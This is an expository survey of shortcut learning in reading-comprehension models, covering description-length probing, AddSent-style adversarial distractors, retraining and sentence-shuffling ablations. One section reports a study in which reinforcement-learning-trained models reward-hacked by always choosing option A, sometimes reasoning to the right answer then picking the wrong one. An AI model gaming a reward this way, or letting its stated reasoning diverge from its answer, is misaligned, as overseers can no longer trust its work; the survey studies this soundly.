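The measure is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with Alice and Bob, who both have the inputs, though only Alice has the labels (here, the correct answers). If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with 1/8 takes three, and one with 0.99 takes almost none.

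Bob doesn't start with a trained model, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, they treat all possible labels as equally likely. Both then train the same model on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. As a formula, the description length is

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

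where the sum runs over all the questions, and p for each question comes from the model trained on the blocks before it. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data. If a model learns a rule from the first few blocks, the later ones are cheap to send. A short description length therefore means that the task is easy to learn from few examples.

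The researchers calculated it for sets of questions where only one shortcut works, with 1,400 questions per set for SQuAD and 4,000 for Natural Questions. The results, averaged over five runs, are in thousands of bits (kbits):

| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
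| Natural Questions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |

On Natural Questions, BERT needed 1.6 bits per question (6,280 bits over 4,000 questions) when answer position was enough to find the answer, and 3.1 when word matching was. On SQuAD the figures were much closer, at 3.3 and 3.5 bits. These figures are per question because a larger dataset takes more bits to send, so the totals for the two datasets can't be compared directly.

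RoBERTa on SQuAD is an exception, with a shorter description length for word matching (3.73 kbits) than for answer position (4.22 kbits). The researchers suggest that RoBERTa can learn word matching better than BERT can. But when all three shortcuts worked on the training questions, RoBERTa still did best on test questions where only position worked. So description length doesn't fully predict which shortcut a model will use when several work.

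Guessing is a natural baseline for multiple choice. With four options it takes two bits per question, or 6 kbits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed 4.16 kbits when word overlap identified the answer and only 0.52 when the telltale word did. On 300 questions from ReClor, a dataset of logical reasoning questions, guessing would take 0.6 kbits. BERT needed 0.33 with the telltale word but 0.55 with overlap, because it had barely begun to learn the overlap rule from so few questions.

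Position may be easy to learn partly because the input already contains it. A preference for early words therefore needs little computation, whereas matching words requires BERT to compare the question with every sentence. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), earlier experiments on images found that when two features predict the label equally well, networks usually favor the one that was easier to read off from their internal values before training.

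### How many counterexamples does training need?

BERT stopped favoring first-sentence answers when about 70% of the training examples were anti-shortcut, meaning questions on which a given shortcut fails. Shinoda and colleagues ran the same experiment for the other shortcuts, using sets of 4,000 RACE questions for the two multiple-choice ones.

With no anti-shortcut examples, BERT did much better on questions where the shortcut worked than on the others, for every shortcut. The two scores became equal when the share of anti-shortcut examples reached 0.8 for the telltale word and 0.9 for word overlap. For word matching and answer type, the gap remained at almost every share. The researchers conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need a smaller share of anti-shortcut examples, and that changing the mix of questions is not enough for shortcuts that are harder to learn.

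This is surprising because one would expect an easily learned shortcut to take more counterexamples to unlearn. Lovering and colleagues found that pattern in 2021 for simple grammatical tasks, as Shinoda and colleagues report. But the two studies used different standards. Lovering and colleagues looked for a low error rate on anti-shortcut examples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on both groups.

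Equal scores are a fair standard for answer position, since first-sentence questions don't seem easier than others. They are a less fair standard for word matching and answer type. A question worded like the sentence that answers it is easier for most readers, and so is a "when" question about a passage with only one date. Even a model that used neither shortcut would probably do better on these questions, so a remaining gap in scores doesn't prove that a model still relies on the shortcut.

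In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this problem by making two versions of each question. In one dataset, the challenging version had several names, dates or places that fit the question, and the model had to recognize a paraphrase to choose among them. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences with the wrong candidates. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on the challenging versions when it trained only on those, and 55 when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions.

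The order of learning helps explain the drop. BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90 on its training questions when trained on shortcut versions, and 350 when trained on challenging ones. When the two were mixed, scores on the shortcut versions rose first. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the model can answer most questions with the shortcut, the few that remain provide little training signal for learning anything more.

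For example, suppose a model has learned only the shortcut and assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on each challenging question, for a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Learning to recognize paraphrases can lower the average loss by at most 0.16 if 10% of the training questions are challenging, but by up to 1.45 if 90% are. Training therefore favors learning this skill much more strongly in the second case.

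### When the answer is always option A

Large language models can also learn to choose answers by position when all the training answers are correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the correct option, then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

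Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model chose option A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26% after this training, compared with 67% after training with shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same training. These problems have no passage, so the results concern the position of an option rather than of evidence in a text.

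Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the correct number in its written reasoning and then chose the wrong option, usually A. Another language model judged that this happened in 66% of the test problems, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. The rate was 19% under a stricter check that compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer. The low score on these problems reflects a learned habit of choosing A rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

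The habit also appeared in other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose option A for 77%, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

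## What do inserted distracting sentences show?

The experiments with skewed training sets show what models can learn when every answer is in the same place. To find out what ordinarily trained models rely on, researchers can edit the test passages instead. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one distracting sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage, leaving the correct answer and its position unchanged.

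### How AddSent builds a sentence

Jia and Liang called their main procedure AddSent. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
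2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the correct one. The researchers had chosen one false answer for each of 26 types, and the one for this type is "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 rules turns the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement. Three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.
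5. The program adds each remaining version to the end of the passage, runs the model on it, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer.

If the program can't change any word in the first step, or no version passes the fourth, the question stays in the test without an added sentence.

Jia and Liang say their choice to put the distracting sentence at the end of the passage was somewhat arbitrary. A sentence at the start would take the place of the topic sentence, and one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

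### How far the scores fell

The researchers ran sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. They also tried a milder version, AddOneSent, which adds one of the approved sentences at random instead of the most damaging one. To check that the questions were still fair, they gave them to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people. These are the F1 scores:

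| | No added sentence | One random sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding a random sentence lowered the models' scores by 28.8 points on average and people's scores by 3.4. No model was robust, but the models' losses varied enough to change their ranking.

Most of the drop in the human score, to 79.5, comes from taking the worst of up to five results rather than from the sentences confusing people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They would get all five versions right only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect. The random sentence is therefore the better comparison.

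Models also took their wrong answers from the added sentence far more often than people did. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models (single and combined versions of BiDAF and a similar network, Match-LSTM) had answered exactly right before the sentence was added and wrongly afterwards. In 96.6% of these failures, the model's answer came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's failures. Jia and Liang also read 100 of BiDAF's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning almost unchanged.

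These failures look like word matching, one of the shortcuts that Shinoda and colleagues later studied. When BiDAF answered correctly despite the added sentence, the question shared a four-word sequence with the original passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it failed. BiDAF also succeeded more often on short questions. Changing one word of a short question may leave few words in common with the added sentence, while a long question still shares many.

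Jia and Liang also tried AddAny, which doesn't produce real sentences but searches for the ten words, in any order, that lower a model's score the most. It lowered the four main models' average from 75.7 to 6.7. The chosen words depend heavily on the model. Those chosen against the single Match-LSTM lowered its score to 7.6, but the single BiDAF still scored 57.1 on them. AddAny therefore mostly measures how far a search can lower a particular model's score, whereas AddSent exposes a weakness that the models share.

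### Retraining and the moved sentence

An obvious remedy is to include distracting sentences in training. Jia and Liang used the first three steps of AddSent to make a distractor for every training question, without having crowdworkers correct them, and trained BiDAF on these and the original questions together. They then tested it on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor at the front of the passage and uses different false answers.

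| Test | BiDAF trained on SQuAD | BiDAF trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining nearly solved AddSent but gained only 4.9 points on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. But AddSentMod changes both the position of the inserted sentence and the false answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each habit contributed.

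Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two changes in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, with an F1 of 84.65 on ordinary questions, and made distractor examples 20% of the training data. Their AddSentDiverse procedure inserts the distractor sentence at a random place and takes its false answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer.

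| Training data | No added sentence | Sentence last | Sentence first | Random place | First, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained with AddSent scored 32.70 points lower on the hardest of these added-sentence tests than on the easiest. Moving the sentence to the front accounts for 27.59 points, or 84% of the drop, and changing the false answers accounts for the other 5.11. The split might be different if the answers were changed first, but Wang and Bansal didn't test new answers with the sentence at the end. In a separate comparison, they trained a model with random placement and the usual false answers. New answers lowered its score by only 3.7 points. Both results suggest that position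 was the main problem.

The first row shows that the position of the added sentence hardly mattered before retraining, since scores with the usual false answers differ by less than two points. The model had no strong tendency to rely on or ignore a particular part of the passage. It learned that tendency from the examples meant to make it more robust.

This happens because AddSent changes where the answers lie. If the distractor is always the last sentence, that sentence never contains the answer, so a model can avoid it without comparing its meaning with the question. Random insertion keeps the distribution of answer sentence positions, counted from either end, almost the same as in the original data.

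### First, middle, last or random

Wang and Bansal then varied only the place of the distractor in training:

| Place in training | F1 with sentence last | F1 with sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Training with the sentence at one end gives the highest score when the test uses the same end and by far the lowest when it uses the other. Random placement costs about three points on each favorable test and has the best average. (The scores for last placement are almost identical to those of the AddSent-trained model in the previous table, so they may come from the same model and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.)

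The researchers also used their explanation to predict that training with the distractor in sixth place would teach a model to avoid answers near the end of the passage much more strongly than training with it in third place. A model can learn how often the distractor is at a given distance from the start and from the end of the passage. SQuAD passages typically have three to seven sentences, so a distractor in sixth place is usually at or near the end, while one in third place can be at the end of a short passage or in the middle of a longer one.

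The results fit the prediction. When trained with the distracting sentence in sixth place, the model scored 77.73 if the sentence came last in the test passage and 64.42 if it came first. When trained with the sentence in third place, the model scored 75.47 and 72.79.

### Position is only one of the cues

A model can also learn to recognize distractors in random places. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted AddSent to the multiple-choice questions of RACE. For each question, they inserted two sentences at random places in the passage. Each sentence combined an altered version of the question with one of the wrong options. In one passage, a boy called Everett wants the town to pay for a skateboard park. An added sentence says that Zimmerman tried to dissuade Mr. Morrison from building an art centre.

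BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. RoBERTa fell from 83.7% to 62.3%, XLNet from 79.9% to 54.1%, and ALBERT, a later variant of BERT, from 86.0% to 69.2%. Human annotators answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 such questions correctly.

Si and colleagues then added distractors to a quarter of the training questions. RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 88.0% on passages with distractors, higher than its 82.1% on ordinary ones. This is suspicious because irrelevant sentences shouldn't make a question easier. The distractors in each altered passage name two of the three wrong options, so a model could narrow the choice to two by rejecting any option they name.

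To test this, the researchers inserted the question followed by its correct answer. Ordinary RoBERTa used the inserted answer and scored 95.8%. The retrained model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was rejecting correct answers because of how they appeared in the text. Random placement had removed the position cue but not this one.

Wang and Bansal's retrained model probably didn't adopt the same rule. In SQuAD, the sentence with the answer is often worded like the question, so a model that rejected all such sentences couldn't have kept an F1 of 83.49 on ordinary questions.

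### Placement in other tests of older models

Questions in *HotpotQA*, a multi-hop dataset, require a system to combine facts from different paragraphs. One question asks which island is 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii. According to the passages, the capital is Honolulu, and Laysan is 808 nautical miles northwest of it. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) added sentences that changed only one link of such a chain. In this example, the added sentence places an island called Guangzhou southwest of the capital.

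The study put the distracting sentence first, last or at a random place in every paragraph. For two of the three models tested, placement changed exact match by at most 2.3 points. The third, DFGN, follows links between names in the text. It scored 55.9 without the sentence, 27.9 with it at the end of the paragraphs and 18.8 with it at the beginning.

In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (Maharana and Bansal, 2020), RoBERTa was also fairly insensitive to where the distractor was placed. The distractors contained the words of the correct answer. For example, the answer to a question about the thermodynamic basis of the steam engine is the Rankine cycle, and the added sentence calls the Rankine cycle the basis of the air engine. Maharana and Bansal penalized models for marking the answer words in the wrong sentence,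 which the usual F1 doesn't do. On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa scored 66.52 with the distractor first, 67.84 with it last and 68.91 with it placed randomly.

The number of inserted sentences made a much larger difference. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 81.17 to 65.50 with one AddSentDiverse sentence, 45.31 with two and 43.49 with three. In all these tests, models that hadn't trained on distractors lost accuracy wherever the sentence was inserted, and only DFGN's loss depended strongly on the position.

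### Distractors and newer models

Researchers were still using AddSent long after it first exposed weaknesses in reading-comprehension models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tested its Llama 3 models on AddSent questions. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) retrained ELECTRA, a small model of BERT's generation, and its exact-match score on AddSent rose from 68.90 to 89.89, within a point of its score on ordinary questions.

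This doesn't answer Jia and Liang's objection, because AddSent always puts the distracting sentence last. The retrained model may also have seen the test answers during training. Its training mix included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the number in the development set, which supplies the test questions for both scores.

Recent work on larger models mostly uses other kinds of questions. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's F1 on multi-hop questions fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when the input included four fake paragraphs that supported a wrong chain of reasoning. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues added a single sentence to multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The sentence used a term from a wrong option but was irrelevant to the diagnosis. In one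 case, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o's response described this as a crucial hint and gave the wrong option, the virus with single-stranded DNA.

Accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 17.9 points, depending on the model and the type of remark. General open models lost nearly 11 points on average and proprietary ones less than 4, with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

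Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found that irrelevant text still impairs capable reasoning models, with a larger effect on harder material. He gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of typically 37 words. The passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason. These problems require long derivations, so the result may reflect the models' reasoning more than how they find an answer in a text.

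An unchanged average doesn't prove that a model ignored the added text either. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant context left GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 78.0%, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

A distractor's similarity to the question still affects accuracy, but not in every task. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy falls and reasoning gets longer as distractors become more similar to the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same loss of accuracy in mathematics and analogy problems, where a similar distractor suggests a competing operation or rule. It found no such loss when models had to follow a chain of facts and the names in the question identified the right chain.

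AddSent often produces distractors of this last kind. In 75 of 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang examined, the added sentence contained a different name from the one in the question, as with "NBC" and "ABC". Newer models may therefore handle many of the sentences that misled BiDAF well, even though other distractors still mislead them.

### Where the sentence does most harm now

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) compares placements on a new, harder version of the medical test. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote several remarks for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that pushed the same model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none where the remark changed the correct answer.

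The researchers tested nine open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and put the same remark at the start, middle or end of the case description. These are the average accuracies:

| Added remark | None | First | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical term in a joke or metaphor | 65.7 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 43.8 |
| Medical detail about someone else | 65.7 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 41.9 |

All nine models did worst when the remark came at the end, directly before the question, but about two thirds of the loss remained when it was elsewhere. The researchers built the test with the remark at the end. If they also chose the remarks by their effect there, the real difference between positions is smaller than the table shows.

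They also measured how accuracy changes when a model always ignores the last sentence of the case, the habit BiDAF seems to have learned from AddSent. To do this, they blocked three models' attention to that sentence. Attention is the mechanism through which later words take in information from earlier ones. Accuracy rose by 18.6 to 30.9 points when the remark was at the end, but fell by 4.9 to 9.1 points when it was at the start or in the middle, because the models then missed a real part of the case and still read the remark.

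*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. A different remedy, switching off 3–10% of the attention heads, greatly reduced this effect.

Hong and colleagues switched off such heads in four models, and average accuracy with a misleading added sentence rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%. Like the retrained RoBERTa on RACE, the models now avoided the option the sentence suggested. Blocking attention to the added sentence gave 64.4% accuracy when the sentence was misleading and 65.0% when it pointed to the correct option, both close to the accuracy without any added sentence.

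## How much does sentence order matter to the score?

Researchers can reorder a passage's sentences, without adding or removing any, to test whether correct answers depend on how the sentences follow from one another. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) used this as one of twelve tests of what a dataset's questions require of a reader.

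### What removing a feature can prove

Each of the twelve tests removes one feature of the text, a method known as ablation. Suppose a model f gives the correct answer y for an input x (a question with its passage), and σ(x) is the same input with the sentences in random order. If

f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

then the question can be answered without the original order. One successful model is enough to establish this, since the claim is only that some way of answering exists.

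A new error is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this model failed without the feature, and another model might succeed. The method also gives no information about questions the model originally answered wrongly, so it needs a reasonably good model.

A reader might also be able to work out the original order of a shuffled passage. Sugawara and colleagues checked for this by hand on 20 questions each from SQuAD 1.1 and RACE, and found almost no cases where a reader could reconstruct shuffled words. They didn't check shuffled sentences, which are often easier to put back in order. In the weather passage, for example, the sentence that begins with "Its" clearly belongs after the one that defines precipitation. A model may have worked out the links between shuffled sentences from their content, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it doesn't use those links.

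### When shuffling changes the meaning

Take this invented passage:

> The Alma sank in 1871. The Bertha sank in 1880. The Clara sank in 1894.

The answer to "When did the Bertha sink?" is 1880 in all six possible orders of the sentences. Now replace the last sentence:

> The Alma sank in 1871. The Bertha sank in 1880. It was carrying coal.

The answer to "What was the Bertha carrying?" is "coal", but the sentence about coal directly follows the one about the Bertha in only two of the six orders. In two others it follows the sentence about the Alma, and in the last two it opens the passage. If the sentence about the Bertha comes first, then the one about the Alma, then the one about coal, most readers would conclude that the Alma was carrying coal.

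The reference answer is still "coal". A model that picks it because the passage mentions no other cargo scores 100, while a model that follows the pronoun and abstains scores 0. Some of the drop in score after shuffling can therefore occur because models correctly read a passage whose meaning has changed.

After a random shuffle of a passage with n sentences, a given sentence has a 1/n chance of still directly following the same sentence as before. That is about one in six for an average SQuAD 1.1 passage and one in 48 for HotpotQA. Shuffling a long passage therefore separates nearly all pairs of adjacent sentences, so a small drop in score means that few of the questions the model could answer depended on those sentences being next to each other.

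### Results on ten datasets

Sugawara and colleagues trained the large version of BERT on ordinary passages and tested it on altered ones, averaging the scores over five random shuffles. The first five datasets below are extractive and use F1, and the others are multiple choice and use accuracy. CoQA contains questions from conversations, DuoRC uses film plots, ARC has science questions, and MCTest and MultiRC use mostly stories. SWAG questions are about what happens next in a video.

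| Dataset | Sentences per passage | Original | Sentences shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 18.8 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| DuoRC | 25.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 35.9 |
| HotpotQA | 47.8 | 63.6 | 53.7 | 43.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 5.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 62.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 6.1 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| ARC | 8.6 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| MCTest | 20.1 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 70.6 |
| MultiRC | 15.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 |
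| RACE | 19.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| SWAG | 1.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

On average, BERT kept 95.4% of its original score with the sentences shuffled and 78.5% with the words shuffled. The first average drops to 94.9% without SWAG, which raises it because its passages have only one sentence.

The loss on SQuAD 1.1 was only 1.3% of the original score, probably because a single sentence is enough to answer most of its questions. In another of the twelve tests, BERT saw only the passage sentences most similar to the question. It still scored 68.5 on SQuAD 1.1, but it scored 16.9 on HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions.

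HotpotQA also had the largest loss from shuffling, at 15.6%. Some of that loss may come from BERT's input limit. BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and HotpotQA passages average about 1,200, so the program cuts them into overlapping sections. Shuffling may put two related sentences in different sections, so that BERT never processes them together. Passage length can't be the whole reason for the loss, since DuoRC's passages are also long, at 25 sentences each, and its loss was 4.0%.

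The total score for SQuAD 2.0 combines two opposite changes. Shuffling the sentences lowered F1 from 82.6 to 78.4 on answerable questions but raised it from 79.9 to 81.9 on unanswerable ones, because the model abstained more often. Shuffling words within sentences moved both scores much further in the same directions, to 38.8 on answerable questions and 90.2 on unanswerable ones.

The multiple-choice percentages also understate the importance of order, because BERT can answer many of these questions correctly without the passage. It scored 61.7 on MultiRC when the researchers removed every word of the passage, so the passage contributed roughly 16.3 points of the original 78.0. Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 2.4 points, which is 3% of the total but 15% of the passage's contribution. The latter share is 19% for ARC, 10% for MCTest and 7% for RACE.

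### Shuffled words and retraining

To keep the answer intact when shuffling words, Sugawara and colleagues cut each sentence of an extractive passage into pieces as long as the answer and then shuffled the pieces. For the weather question with the answer "within a cloud", the pieces have three words each, and one possible result is:

> or ice crystals / Drops grow as / within a cloud / with other droplets / smaller droplets collide

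A reader can still guess what this means. When the answer is a single word like "gravity", every word of the sentence moves separately and much less of the meaning remains, so the test is milder for questions with long answers.

The researchers took 20 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 20 from RACE, all of which BERT had answered correctly, and asked people whether the altered passages still supported the answers. When words were shuffled within sentences, people found support for the answers to 70% of the SQuAD questions and 75% of the RACE questions. BERT answered 70.5% and 85% correctly. When words were shuffled across the whole passage, people found support for the answers to only 30% of the RACE questions, but BERT still answered 75% correctly. It probably used clues in the answer options, since its accuracy on RACE was 41.0% without the passage.

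An error that appears only after a passage is shuffled is weak evidence that the question requires normal word order, because the model may have failed only because scrambled text was unfamiliar. When BERT also trained on passages with words shuffled within sentences, its F1 on such passages in SQuAD 1.1 rose from 62.1 to 82.4, which means that about 70% of the original loss had come from this unfamiliarity. Across the ten datasets, the share of the original score that BERT kept rose from 78.5% to 91.8%. With words shuffled over the whole passage, it rose from 61.6% to 80.1%.

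On HotpotQA, the retrained model scored 66.8 on scrambled passages, while ordinary BERT scored 63.6 on normal ones. This may be because the scrambled passages were cut into pieces as long as the answer, which reveals the answer's length. A model trained on such passages could learn to use this, which would make the retrained scores on the extractive datasets somewhat too high. The researchers didn't run the retraining experiment with shuffled sentences.

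### Shuffled passages and missing questions

Sen and Saffari shuffled test sentences in five datasets, using the base version of BERT trained on ordinary passages. They also tried removing part or all of the question. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Original | Sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
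| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

The score fell by a third on TriviaQA and by a fifth on NewsQA, which have the longest passages, as Sen and Saffari point out. Length doesn't explain everything, because the score fell by 12% on Natural Questions, which has the shortest passages, and by only 7% on SQuAD 2.0. As with HotpotQA, the model also had to read the long passages in sections, which here were at most 384 tokens.

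QuAC's small loss is less impressive than it looks, because the model's score was only 33.3 to begin with. QuAC's questions come from conversations, but the model was given each one without the earlier turns. With no question, it still scored 20.2.

The SQuAD 2.0 score of 49.5 without a question comes mostly from abstaining. The Natural Questions result is more worrying, because BERT kept 68% of its score when it saw only the first word of each question. That word is often enough to tell whether the answer should be a person, a date or a place.

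On SQuAD 2.0, shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 5.1 points here, but by only 1.2 in the experiment by Sugawara and colleagues. They used a larger BERT, which may be better at working out how shuffled sentences fit together, but the two studies also differ in other settings, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

### Do the models rely on position or not?

Sen and Saffari concluded from the shuffling results that models do not rely on naive approaches like using position. This conclusion seems to conflict with the experiment by Ko and colleagues in which BERT failed on most answers outside the first sentence.

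The difference lies in the training data. Ko and colleagues trained that model only on questions with answers in the first sentence, while Sen and Saffari used ordinary training sets, where answers appear throughout the passage. A shuffling test would easily have caught the first model. After a random shuffle of six sentences, the answer is in the first sentence one time in six, and the earlier formula for this model gives an expected score of

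F1 = 12.12 + 73.69 × 1/6 = 24.4

If every answer in a test set were in the first sentence, shuffling the sentences would therefore lower this model's score from 85.81 to about 24. BERT trained on all of SQuAD 1.1 did equally well on first-sentence answers and on others, so moving the answers should hardly affect it. That fits the 1.2-point loss Sugawara and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

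The conclusion is safer for SQuAD than for TriviaQA. Shuffling both moves the answer and breaks the order of the text, and either could explain TriviaQA's 20-point loss. SQuAD's small loss is easier to interpret because it suggests that neither change mattered much, unless their effects cancelled out. Shuffling only the other sentences, with the answer sentence left in place, would measure the effect of broken order more directly.

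Sentence shuffling also can't expose a habit of looking for answers next to the question's words, since words in the same sentence stay together.

### Word order in newer language models

Large language models can also tolerate changes in word order. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), shuffling all the words in the facts needed to answer a question had little effect on the models tested. The paper notes that a model might restore the word order internally before it answers. If so, the result shows that the model can handle scrambled text, not that it ignores grammar. Ablations of sentence order have the same gap.

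In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, Han and Ji (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions about research papers and moved some of the tokens by up to five places. Its score was 42.53 on the original text, 42.34 with 5% of the tokens shuffled and 37.39 with 50%.

They attribute this tolerance to the model's attention. They found that the attention score between two words is roughly the sum of two terms, one for the distance between the words and one for the content of the earlier word. Moving a word a few places changes only the distance term, so the model can still find the word by its meaning.

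Some changes in word order, unlike scrambling, keep a sentence grammatical. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rearrange sentences while preserving their meaning, for example from active to passive, and then tested 23 models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. F1 fell by 2.7 points on average, with losses ranging from 1.7 points for Mistral Large to 5.8 for the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3.

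Some of this loss may come from scoring. GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.0 points on F1 but only 0.3 on a measure that gives credit for paraphrased answers, so many of its new answers were probably close in meaning to the reference.

### Reordered sentences and documents

Reordering a passage of independent facts moves the evidence without breaking links between sentences, so it can separate the effect of position from that of structure. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) built such passages from hints about an answer. The models, all fairly small, generally did better when the hints that narrow down the answer most came first than when they came last. The effect was limited, but broken pronoun references and arguments can't explain it.

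Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether 18 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 models, could find a fact inserted into a long text. All 18 did better on average when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order. Chroma had expected the opposite, since an inserted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and didn't find the cause. The fact needed for the answer was in one self-contained sentence, which shuffling couldn't damage, so the result doesn't apply to questions whose evidence is spread over several sentences.

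Order matters more when a model has to judge whether a source contradicts a claim. *eTracer* (2026) reports that shuffling the source's sentences lowered the F1 for detecting contradictions by 21.1%, with similar losses in three different shuffles. The contradicting text was always at the end of the source, so shuffling also moved it. The paper argues that position isn't the cause, because the model reached an accuracy of 0.75 on natural contradictions located anywhere in a document. That accuracy shows the model can find contradictions elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how much of the 21.1% loss came from moving them.

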